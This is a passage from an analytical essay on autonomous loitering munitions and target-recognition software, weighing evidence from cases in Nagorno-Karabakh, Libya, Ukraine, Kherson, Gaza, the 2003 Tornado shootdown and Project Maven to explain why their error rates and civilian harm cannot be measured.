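Developers can reasonably reply that much of this evidence is old. A network that tells 40 civilian vehicles apart with 96% accuracy does a much harder job than the Lincoln system of 1993, which had to sort targets into three types. The new tests also let developers find and correct weaknesses, for example by training on more scenes and angles. Dougherty called training on non-target vehicles the surest way to stop a recogniser from reporting them as targets.

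Some newer recognisers also let the user define a class in ordinary words, without retraining. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that picked out two medical trucks from a group of similar army trucks in a photograph. This could help with the ambulance problem, at least where the markings are visible.

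The measured results come from an easier setting, in which a drone looked for unexploded munitions on otherwise empty runways. The recogniser correctly named 68% of 410 objects, but only 28% of the artillery shells. The shell descriptions relied mainly on shape and dull colour, which also fit other munitions on the runway. Precise wording is of little use if the targets have few distinctive visible features. The 21 runway layouts covered only about 0.09 km² in total, so a single false alarm would have amounted to 11 per square kilometre. The test was therefore too small to establish the low false-alarm rates that a wide search needs.

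Combining sensors should remove many lookalikes, because a rock that looks like a truck on radar may look nothing like one in an infrared image. Dougherty's study describes this as an expected benefit but gives no figures for it. In the best case, two sensors make independent errors, each at the same rates as the ordinary recogniser. If the munition attacks only when both report a truck, the expected number of lookalikes reported in the invented large region falls from 20 to 0.2. The expected numbers of civilian and military trucks reported each fall by only 10%, from 180 to 162 and from 18 to 16.2.

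The share of reports that are military trucks therefore rises only from 8.3% to 9.1%, the same share a perfect recogniser would achieve. To do better, the second sensor would have to measure something that distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones. Developers would also have to test it on civilian trucks from the region where it will be used, since a feature that only military trucks have in one country may be common on farm trucks in another.

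## What loitering munitions have been set to attack and what they hit

Testers who place the vehicles themselves can tell afterwards which of the recognition software's identifications were wrong. To learn as much from an attack in war, an investigator would need to know what area and class of object the munition was set to attack, whether a person or the software chose the target, what the munition hit, and whose it was. Outsiders have rarely established all of this for any one attack.

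Bode and Watts collected the makers' descriptions of the 24 loitering munitions they studied. Makers of eight of the 24 advertise software that recognises targets or objects. Manufacturers often describe a munition as "autonomous" while also promising that a person approves each target. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and adds that it strikes "operator-designated targets". WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but only against targets already selected. If a person marks the object and the munition only flies to it, the instruction does not define the target by class.

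Bode and Watts still suspect that these munitions have a latent ability to find and strike targets unaided. If so, the same aircraft could attack a target chosen by an operator on one flight and anything matching a stored object class on the next, and a witness on the ground couldn't tell the difference. This difficulty recurs in all three wars they studied, in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

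### The Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh

The Harop can home in on a radar's signal, as the Harpy does, but it also carries cameras, so it can attack targets that don't transmit. Azerbaijan probably used it in April 2016, during a flare-up of its conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that a Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers and killed seven of them. Bode and Watts think this may have been the first use of any loitering munition in combat. Online footage appears to show a Harop over the area, but the account of the bus strike comes from Armenia, a party to the conflict.

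If the Harop worked as IAI describes, an operator saw the bus on video and chose it. A bus taking fighters to the front can be a military objective because of how it is used, like the requisitioned van, so an operator who knew who was aboard could have had good grounds for the attack. A munition set to attack buses would have hit the same bus without anyone having those grounds, and the wreckage would not show which had happened. *Time* magazine raised the possibility that the seven were the first people killed by a "killer robot". Bode and Watts reply that nobody can judge this without knowing the details of the strike.

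The war of autumn 2020 produced more evidence, but it is no easier to interpret. Azerbaijan had roughly 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. A video from that October appears to show a Harop destroying a radar from an Armenian S-300 air-defence system. According to the analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, Azerbaijan reportedly found such radars by converting old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sending them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the defenders' radars tracked the biplanes, Harops picked up the signals and dived on the radars.

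If this account is right, the region was the ground around the Armenian air defences and the class was transmitting radars. The bait also supplied evidence of use that a list of frequencies can't, because a radar that comes on and follows an approaching military-looking aircraft is behaving as an air-defence radar would. In the odds form, the bait raises the chance of a match much more for military radars than for civilian ones. This is a rare example of an attacker improving the evidence about use without improving the recogniser. It is unknown whether an operator also approved each radar on video.

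As the war went on, Azerbaijan used its loitering munitions against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Attacks on supply lines would carry the risk of mistaking a civilian truck for a military one. Open-source analysts counted Armenian trucks and jeeps among the vehicles destroyed, but did not specify which munition hit which vehicle. A count of military losses would also leave out a farmer's truck hit by mistake. Fighting reached towns as well, but Bode and Watts could not establish whether loitering munitions were used there.

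### The Kargu-2 in Libya

One paragraph in a United Nations panel of experts' report of more than 500 pages is the basis for the common belief that a machine first chose a human target by itself in Libya in March 2020. At the time, the internationally backed government in Tripoli was driving back forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supported the government, whose equipment included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about 7 kg and can fly for half an hour and up to 10 km.

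The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 was in its autonomous mode during an attack, although newspapers took its wording to mean that one had attacked people on its own. The "or" makes it unclear which aircraft made any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" could describe a person at the controls. The sentence about connectivity concerns how the weapons were programmed. The panel mentioned significant casualties in the fighting but did not explicitly say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

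STM, the manufacturer, denied the story in June 2021. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". But STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and its 2018 promotional video shows the software apparently identifying a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then strikes. After the panel's report, STM described only the navigation as autonomous. Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed its language without changing the drone.

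That seems the best reading, and it undermines the denial without proving the panel right. Even the older advertising is ambiguous, because in the autonomous attack it describes, the operator chooses a place by entering the target's coordinates and the drone does the rest. The Kargu-2 could probably have searched for a class of object in 2020, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

The panel described those who came under attack as "supply convoys and retreating troops". If the weapon did attack autonomously, its software would have needed a class such as "truck" or "person", because a retreat cannot be recognised from camera images. On a desert road used only by Haftar's columns, "truck" might have been specific enough. If families were leaving by the same road, it would have covered their trucks too. We cannot tell from this case, the most famous one of an autonomous attack, whether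 a class description caused any harm, because the panel did not give the class, the area or the traffic on the road.

### The KUB, the Lancet and the V2U in Ukraine

According to many English-language articles, Russia's KUB, a small loitering munition, uses artificial intelligence to recognise and classify targets. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a fact sheet from the Kalashnikov Group, which owns the KUB's manufacturer, ZALA Aero. The sheet describes a recognition system that ZALA was developing, but it does not mention the KUB.

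In March 2022, Ukrainian officials reported that a KUB carrying a kilogram of explosive and metal balls had come down on a tall building in Podil, a historic district of central Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Photographs from the same weeks show other KUBs lying almost intact in the city, where they had either malfunctioned or been thrown off course by Ukrainian jamming. The place where such a munition lands doesn't show what its operators meant to hit, and the KUB in Podil could just as well have been passing over the district's churches, museums and flats as targeting them. A video that Russia's defence ministry released in May shows a KUB hitting a Ukrainian howitzer, which is much more clearly a military object, but the footage comes from the side that fired the munition.

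The Lancet-3, also from ZALA, and the Kargu-2 are the only munitions in the survey for which Bode and Watts found any reference to artificial intelligence. Russian forces have used the Lancet mainly against artillery, armoured vehicles and air defences. An operator normally watches through its camera, and the software may do no more than track an object the operator has marked. If the software also proposes objects by class, it partly determines which target is chosen. Video of the final dive cannot show whether it did so.

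In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian drone flown in the Sumy region, could search for and select targets by itself. It said the drone used a small computer built around a Jetson Orin, a module made by the American company Nvidia. This evidence of the drone's abilities comes from an enemy that had examined the wreckage, and it doesn't link any V2U strike to a class of object the drone was set to attack. In the same month, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* stressed that such drones need long testing before their software can cope with different battlefields.

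### Ten quadcopters set to attack anything

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a 2024 Ukrainian test in which drones would destroy anything in a given area. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to the retelling in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what the developers called "Terminator Mode". They sent back no video. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

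The weapon could attack any class of object in the region, so only the choice of region separated targets from everything else. That may have been enough near a front line that most civilians had left, but the same setting would also cover Ukrainian soldiers, medics, the wounded and anyone who had stayed behind. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which he evidently meant as praise.

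The test is unusual because someone on the launching side has described it openly. He also sells drones, and the evidence comes from inspecting the ground afterwards, with no film of the attacks. If one drone hit each of the two soldiers and one hit the truck, the other seven are unaccounted for and may have crashed or found no target. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine does not allow drones to make the final choice of a human target on their own, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen the rule.

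### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near the station and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reported in August, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that the drone had no pilot.

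Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. Near the station, its software was supposed to use the camera's images to pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall first. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building beside the station.

The claim that software was choosing the target rests on several findings, and they do not all support it equally.

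| Finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antenna, and a group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio | A drone flying to preset coordinates needs no radio either |
| They carried a camera and a Jetson Orin | The drone could analyse images on board | The software might only have been finding the way |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone steered by landmarks | These images have no bearing on how it picked a target |
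| The code listed kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The drone selected objects by class | Only the Ukrainian side has described this code publicly |

The decisive finding is the drone's code, which investigators could read only because nobody had encrypted the computer. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated images have misled people testing recognition software before, so the drone's accuracy at a real petrol station is uncertain.

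Outsiders have confirmed less. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had come down without exploding. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza (2026), summarising the article, notes that it does not include the wreckage of the fatal drone. Resellers widely stock the module for a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile. Its presence shows that a weapon could run recognition software, but not that it did.

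Ukraine has reasons to publicise a Russian "killer robot", but it has been testing such weapons itself, so the accusation could also draw criticism to Ukraine. Investigators had also found drones of the same design, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before the July attack. The claim that nobody was piloting the drone seems well supported. The drone was probably searching for propane tanks, but this conclusion depends on officials' reading of code that they have not published.

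Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, calls this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her claim covers only civilian deaths from Russian drones. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, an autonomous killing had already occurred in the Ukrainian test of 2024.

### What went wrong at the petrol station

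According to the published account, the machine did not misidentify civilians as soldiers in this case.

People limited the region to one petrol station and whatever stood around it. The class was apparently propane tanks. A petrol station's tanks are civilian objects unless an army is using them, so the class was civilian from the start. An army can make a station a military objective by filling its vehicles there, but nobody has publicly given that reason for attacking this one. Air-defence officials in the city told Kramer that Russia had been testing the drones on pumps and tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets.

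The dairy's truck in the valley was at risk because the instruction covered more than the commander wanted, but the instruction in Zaporizhzhia seems to have covered exactly what the people who gave it wanted. If the station was an ordinary one, every tank was a same-class non-target and the intended set was empty, because that set includes only objects the attacker may lawfully attack. Better recognition would have made the drone more likely to hit a tank, and a smaller region would have contained the same tanks. Neither remedy helps when the people giving the instruction deliberately choose a civilian class.

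The three deaths followed a failure of navigation. The drone flew into a wall, and nobody has suggested that its software mistook the wall for a tank. A recogniser's error rates would not include this crash, because they count only wrong labels. The people died because they were close to the explosion, so their deaths were bystander harm. That term fits a little loosely, because the drone hit the wall without attacking it.

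With better navigation, the drone would have flown on to the propane tanks, and a burning tank is also dangerous to people nearby. The attack could have gone as designed at every step and still killed as many people or more.

It is hard to tell how much the artificial intelligence contributed. A drone flying to preset coordinates might have hit the same wall. A pilot might have steered around it, but having a pilot does not guarantee restraint. Drone attacks in Kherson, many of them with piloted quadcopters, killed at least 30 civilians between May and December 2024, according to city figures cited by Human Rights Watch.

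Kramer notes that some experts want weapons to carry such software because, unlike an artillery shell, it can make a decision before striking. The argument has some force if the software is programmed to hold fire in some cases. A drone that turned away when it detected people beside the tanks would be safer than a shell. No published account of the Molniya mentions such an instruction. Without one, the camera helps the drone find the tanks but does not reduce the danger to a student standing near them.

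Later reports have obscured who chose the target. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a software-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, operators selected the station and the drone failed to reach it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' worry that machines will determine what counts as a legitimate target. That worry is reasonable for other weapons, but here people had already made that decision when they chose a petrol station.

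### The Crimean tests and the choices left to people

Ukraine's tests in Crimea could be a closer example of the truck problem. In Kramer (2026), *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov described a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not mass-producing it. He did not give the region or class of object the drones were set to attack, the number of flights, or what they hit.

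Ukraine's wider campaign in Crimea may indicate what such a drone might look for. According to Michigan Public (2026), Ukrainian drones struck supply routes, railway bridges and ferry crossings in the early summer. The Associated Press' *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026) adds oil depots. An attacker can target a bridge by its coordinates, without specifying an object class. Lorries on a supply route move, so a description such as "lorry" becomes attractive once jamming has cut the link to the pilot. But people in Crimea also depend on lorries for food and fuel. It is unknown whether any of the reported strikes involved the test drones.

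In August 2026, Meduza wrote that there had been no reports of deaths from the Crimean tests. Neither Meduza nor Fedorov mentions a civilian lorry among the objects hit. This is only slightly reassuring, because Russia controls access to the peninsula, and the family of a driver killed on the road could not know whether a pilot or software had selected his lorry. If Ukraine has flown only a handful of these drones, we would also expect no reported deaths even if the weapon were fairly dangerous.

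Other tests in 2026 left more of the choice to people. In September, a Swedish drone flew under a rule that confined it to an area people had drawn on a map. This fixes the region, as the choice of one petrol station did in Zaporizhzhia, but how much protection this gives depends on what the person drawing the area knows about the traffic inside it.

In Ukrainian trials the same year, an operator first marked the object. Both sides already commonly use such software for the final part of an attack, after a pilot has picked the target. A wrong target is then the operator's mistake, unless the software loses the marked lorry and locks on to the vehicle next to it.

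The operator's judgement still depends on what the picture shows. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target recognition now works at about 1 km on average in combat, up from 300 m, and at 2 km in the best conditions. Through the same camera, a lorry at 1 km fills about one eleventh as much of the picture as at 300 m. An operator who marks it at 1 km may see little more than that it is a lorry, which is all a class description would specify. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, the drone also takes 36 seconds to arrive instead of 11, which gives the lorry more time to pull up beside a bus queue.

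### Why nobody can compute an error rate

An error rate would need every column of the following table, for every attack, and then the owner or user of each object hit.

| Case | Region | Class | Who or what chose the object | What it hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop, 2016 | Unknown | None, if an operator chose | Probably an operator | A bus, by the Armenian account |
| Harop, 2020 | Around Armenian air defences | Possibly transmitting radars | Unknown | At least one radar, judging by video |
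| Kargu-2, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | An area at the front | Anything | Software | Two soldiers and a truck, by the maker's account |
| Molniya, 2026 | One petrol station | Propane tanks, apparently | Operators chose the station; software was to choose the tank | A wall |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Software | Unknown |

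More complete entries would still not give a false-report rate, which also requires a count of the non-targets that came into the sensor's view and were not reported as targets. The cat traps' cameras supplied that count, but nobody has published one for a munition. The Molniya apparently never got as far as reporting a tank, so even the best-documented attack provides no known reports, right or wrong, from which to calculate a rate.

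The share of attacks that hit a wrong object should be easier to estimate, since it requires data only on the attacks, but the 2024 test has too few known results to establish much. Suppose that three drones hit the two soldiers and the truck, that all three were proper targets, and that the hits were independent. A drone that hit the wrong object 63% of the time would still hit three right targets in about one of every twenty sets of three attacks (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05). Even on these generous assumptions, three good results cannot rule out a weapon that is wrong more often than right. The seven drones whose results are unknown add to the uncertainty.

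Adding the cases together would not help much, because they involve different sensors, classes and places, and in several a person may have chosen the object. The software also changes. CSIS notes that recognisers need constant updates with new battlefield data as the enemy changes its camouflage, so a rate measured for one version might not apply to the version in use a few months later.

Armies do keep figures on how often strikes succeed, because commanders need them. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation makes a Ukrainian drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. But a higher success rate does not show how many wrong objects the drones hit. A crew that mistakes a civilian lorry for an enemy one may well record the strike as a success, and only somebody who traced the lorry's owner would find the mistake.

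The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Kokhanovskyy talked about his test at a press event, and STM promoted a strike on a pick-up truck until the publicity turned bad. Reporters investigated Zaporizhzhia because three people had died there. A munition that burned an empty van on a back road would probably be neither promoted nor investigated. Physical evidence is biased too, because a drone that works destroys its own computer when it explodes. The two computers that reporters photographed survived because the drones carrying them failed to explode.

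## What happens when people apply or supervise the same kind of rule

For most attacks by loitering munitions, outsiders cannot tell whether the instruction or the software caused a wrong hit. This is easier to tell when people identify the targets. A pilot watching live video seldom mistakes a shed for a truck, so if pilots attack every vehicle in an area and civilians die, faulty recognition is unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot may also want to kill civilians.

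### Any vehicle in the red zone

Since July 2024, Russian drone pilots on the southern bank of the Dnipro have attacked people on the Ukrainian-held side, in and around the city of Kherson. Telegram channels linked to the pilots' units posted a map with about 45.5 square kilometres coloured red. An October 2024 post about the red area read, "Our teams will destroy any transport." The published rule defined targets by region and class of object, with no time limit.

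*They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, found attacks on civilians in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 km of river. It drew on interviews with 91 people from the area, more than 300 videos and over 600 Telegram posts. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones there between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) concentrates on two districts, Antonivka and Dniprovskyi. It drew on interviews with 59 people and 83 videos from Telegram channels, and documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to deliberately target civilians or civilian objects.

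The pilots could see what they were attacking. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the Commission found that the people and vehicles in the videos were visibly civilian. Pilots hit buses, taxis and ambulances, and sometimes waited for a car to stop and its doors to open before dropping the explosive. One drone followed a white Mercedes van for 500 metres, then hit the roof above the driver's seat, killing Petro, a 67-year-old man who was driving his wife home from their grocery shop. The pilot had not misidentified the van, because the rule made any vehicle in the red zone a target.

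A caption on another video shows how a rule of this kind can lead people to treat anyone in a targeted class as a soldier. A drone chased Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled through Antonivka, and wounded her with a grenade. The channel that posted the footage captioned it "Ukrainian Armed Forces soldiers ride bicycles."

Some vehicles in the zone were probably military, because Ukrainian troops hold positions throughout Kherson. Human Rights Watch advises Ukraine to make any civilian vehicles that its forces use there distinguishable from others. Even though its researchers could replay the videos, they often could not tell whether civilians were using the vehicle or house under attack, because the picture was poor or showed no people. The researchers did not study attacks on clearly military targets, so they give no estimate of the share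 of attacks that hit civilians.

A published warning can prompt civilians to leave, making the remaining traffic more military, but it still leaves those who can't easily go at risk. Many people left Antonivka, whose population fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 in December. Those who stayed were mostly older people and others who could not easily leave. Drone attacks had closed most of the local shops, so they had to travel through the red zone to buy food. Human Rights Watch also points out that such a warning has no legal effect. Civilians who remain are still protected, and a pilot must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

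The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder, and that their primary purpose was to spread terror. If so, the rule covered what its users wanted to hit, as at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and was not a clumsy attempt to describe military vehicles. The Kherson case therefore provides little evidence about commanders who write too broad a rule by mistake, but much stronger evidence about human control, because a person chose each target on live video and this did not protect the civilians on screen. The Telegram posts are not the pilots' orders, which remain unpublished, although the Commission judged that the footage could only have come from the drones' own video feeds.

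By October 2025, the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had traced the attacks along 300 km of the river and across three regions. Local authorities in those regions, cited by CNN, reported more than 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Russia does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions about the drones. It also did not reply to Human Rights Watch, but has repeatedly denied targeting civilians. Russia accuses Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia using drone strikes to drive Ukrainian civilians from their homes* (2025), the Commission could draw no conclusions about those claims, partly because it had no proper access and Russia did not respond.

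### A line that nobody marked

The Israeli army's rule for the edge of the Gaza Strip had a clearer military purpose. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army widened the closed strip along the border fence, which soldiers called "the perimeter", from about 300 metres to between 800 and 1,500. Breaking the Silence's *The Perimeter* (2025) collects testimony from soldiers who cleared and guarded it. The organisation, founded by Israeli veterans, campaigns against the occupation. It puts the area at 55 to 58 square kilometres, about 16% of the Strip. That included some 35% of Gaza's farmland.

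According to the testimonies, soldiers were to keep Palestinians out by shooting at those who crossed a line on the army's maps. The details varied between units. A captain who served near the border in November 2023 said that anyone who crossed the line counted as a threat and was "sentenced to death". A sergeant in northern Gaza in August 2024 described a narrower rule to Breaking the Silence, under which soldiers were to kill adult men but fire warning shots to drive away women and children.

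The narrower rule probably spared few of the people at risk. It excluded well over half of Gaza's population, but the same sergeant said that most of those who entered the area were men, and that women and children did not come into it. The rule also didn't distinguish farmers from fighters, since either could be adult men.

Soldiers had a reason to treat a person's presence in a closed zone as evidence that the person was a fighter. The sergeant asked who would walk into a known "dead zone" except someone who wanted to die or was ready to risk it. This reasoning can be right, but it depends on how often fighters and civilians enter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 fighters and 10,000 civilians live near a closed zone. If 20% of the fighters and 0.01% of the civilians enter on a given day, soldiers would see two fighters and one civilian. If 0.5% of the civilians enter, because they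 don't know where the line is or need something on the other side, soldiers would see two fighters and 50 civilians.

Neither condition seems to have held in the perimeter. The sergeant said the line had no marking on the ground that Palestinians knew about, and that reservists kept asking whether anyone had told the Palestinians about it. In The Guardian's *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create 'kill zone', soldiers say*, a soldier suggests that people learned where the line was because enough of them had died or been injured crossing it. Hunger gave them a reason to cross anyway. A warrant officer described Palestinians who came back "again and again after we fired at them", apparently with bags to pick mallow, an edible plant that grew there because nobody went near it.

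Adding behaviour to the rule did not necessarily help. A captain told Breaking the Silence that in the Netzarim Corridor, another closed area, "messing with the ground" was code for planting a bomb. The suspicion had a basis, because bombs had killed soldiers. But the captain noted that someone bending down may be tying a shoelace or picking a flower, and that drone video, shot from far above, often cannot show which. Anyone gathering mallow would fit the description. The captain said that when officials announced how many terrorists the army had killed, the truth was "we just don't know".

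The army applied the same kind of rule to buildings, treating a house's location inside the perimeter as reason enough to demolish it. A sergeant-major quoted by The Jerusalem Post said that of the hundreds of houses the soldiers destroyed, at least a few dozen had clear signs of militant use, including hostages' belongings. His account allows a very rough estimate of the error. Soldiers may have missed signs in other houses, but most of the demolished houses seem to have been targeted only because of their location.

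The Israeli military told The Jerusalem Post that it acts only against military targets and "terror actors", follows international law and warns civilians in areas where it operates. It called the zone vital for preventing another attack like the one on 7 October. The government had made a similar argument earlier, in the Israeli Supreme Court case *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff*, where it justified restrictions on movement by the heightened risk of attacks from the land beside the barrier. That risk is a good reason to watch the land closely, but it does not establish who any particular person there is.

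The Guardian interviewed four of the soldiers, who corroborated their accounts, and Breaking the Silence says it verifies testimony before publishing. Testimony from about a dozen soldiers can establish that such orders existed in some units, but not how many people died under them or how many of the dead were fighters. ACLED's *Expanded buffer zone in Gaza poses deadly threat to Palestinians despite ceasefire* (2025) reports at least 12 Palestinians killed while approaching the zone in about the first four weeks of the ceasefire that began in January 2025.

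Investigators can miss the error if they judge a shooting by the rule. Between 2005 and 2013, a Palestinian rights group filed about two dozen complaints about deaths and injuries near the fence. Human Rights Watch reports that the army opened no criminal investigations. In the responses the group received, the army said that the victim had broken the access restrictions or that the shooting was within the rules of engagement. This kind of review confirms that the rule covered the victim without establishing whether the victim was a fighter.

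### The Tornado and the stored missile profile

People recognised the targets themselves in Kherson and Gaza, but in Kuwait in 2003 a machine did so and a crew decided whether to fire. Two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. A Patriot battery is a ground-based radar with missiles that can hit aircraft and other missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

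The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. At 2.48 a.m. local time, the Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was descending through about 18,000 feet towards Ali Al Salem air base. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars much as the Harpy does, apparently coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no answer and fired one missile.

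The computer compared the Tornado's flight path and other characteristics with a stored profile. Its programmers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were, in the inquiry's words, "very broad". The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq. In a statement to Parliament, Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, listed the "wide classification criteria" among the causes.

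This error falls between a bad instruction and bad recognition. The Tornado was a lookalike for a missile, but nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that the radar measured its speed, height or course wrongly. The software compared correct measurements with a description that also fitted a friendly aircraft coming in to land. A more precise radar could still have led to the same error, whereas a narrower description might have saved the crew.

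Whoever writes such a description has a reason to make it broad, because a profile limited to known Iraqi weapons might not match an unexpected type of missile that could destroy the battery. How much harm a broad description could cause depends on what else is flying. In March 2003, coalition aircraft were crossing Kuwait constantly, and many had to descend towards an airfield.

The crew could have overruled the computer, but several things made that unlikely:

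- They had about one minute to decide. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on recognising false alarms.
- Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.
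- They had not loaded the codes for one of the two kinds of IFF that coalition aircraft used.

The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. The computer had already used the lack of an IFF answer as one of the characteristics that identified a hostile missile. When the crew challenged the aircraft and heard nothing, it must have felt like confirmation, but it was the same evidence again, caused by the same broken transponder.

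The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF and that both aircraft were following the published approach procedures. It argues that a crew who knew this would have been more likely to override the classification. It also cites an American finding that poorly trained operators and heavy automation can together make a system fully automatic in practice.

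American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that nobody had been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. It also faulted the planning of the Tornado's route, which took no account of where the batteries were. According to the inquiry, a working IFF transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but with so many causes, nobody can say that a tighter profile alone would have done so.

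### A vehicle near Barisha

Unlike the Patriot's computer, which gave its crew a wrong label, American software seems to have given a commander a correct one in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

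The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so the account of the detection rests on her reporting. What the commander saw or knew about the vehicle before ordering the attack is not public.

If the men were farm workers, as they appear to have been, their vehicle belonged to the target class but was not a target. The software correctly detected a vehicle. A less accurate recogniser might have missed the men, as the people watching had, which fits the formula for wrong reports. Whether detection harms or protects civilians depends on how a person responds to a report of a "vehicle". A commander who learns of a civilian car early may be able to keep fire away from it.

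The Maven software reached Somalia in December 2017, at an air base used by US special forces. By then, the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, with raids and drone strikes for over a decade. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence for the claim that it made targeting more accurate.

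The second finding is easier to accept than the claim that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent. More strikes under looser rules would probably have harmed more civilians with or without Maven. Separating the two effects would require knowing which strikes used the software, but the extent of its use in strikes remains classified. Comparing civilian deaths per strike would account for the larger number of strikes but not for the looser rules. The software may therefore have increased civilian harm, had no effect on it, or even reduced it slightly. The same problem applies to claims that the software protects civilians, though the people who advertise it that way hold the data that could show whether it does.

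### What a human check adds

The invented large region and its ordinary recogniser can be used to calculate how much it helps to have a person review the machine's reports before an attack. Suppose one reviewer sees only the image the software used, and examines it carefully enough to reject everything that isn't a truck. A second reviewer also knows something about who uses the trucks, perhaps from watching where they load, and approves 90% of the military trucks and 10% of the civilian ones. In the last two rows, the second reviewer has time to check only a third of the reports.

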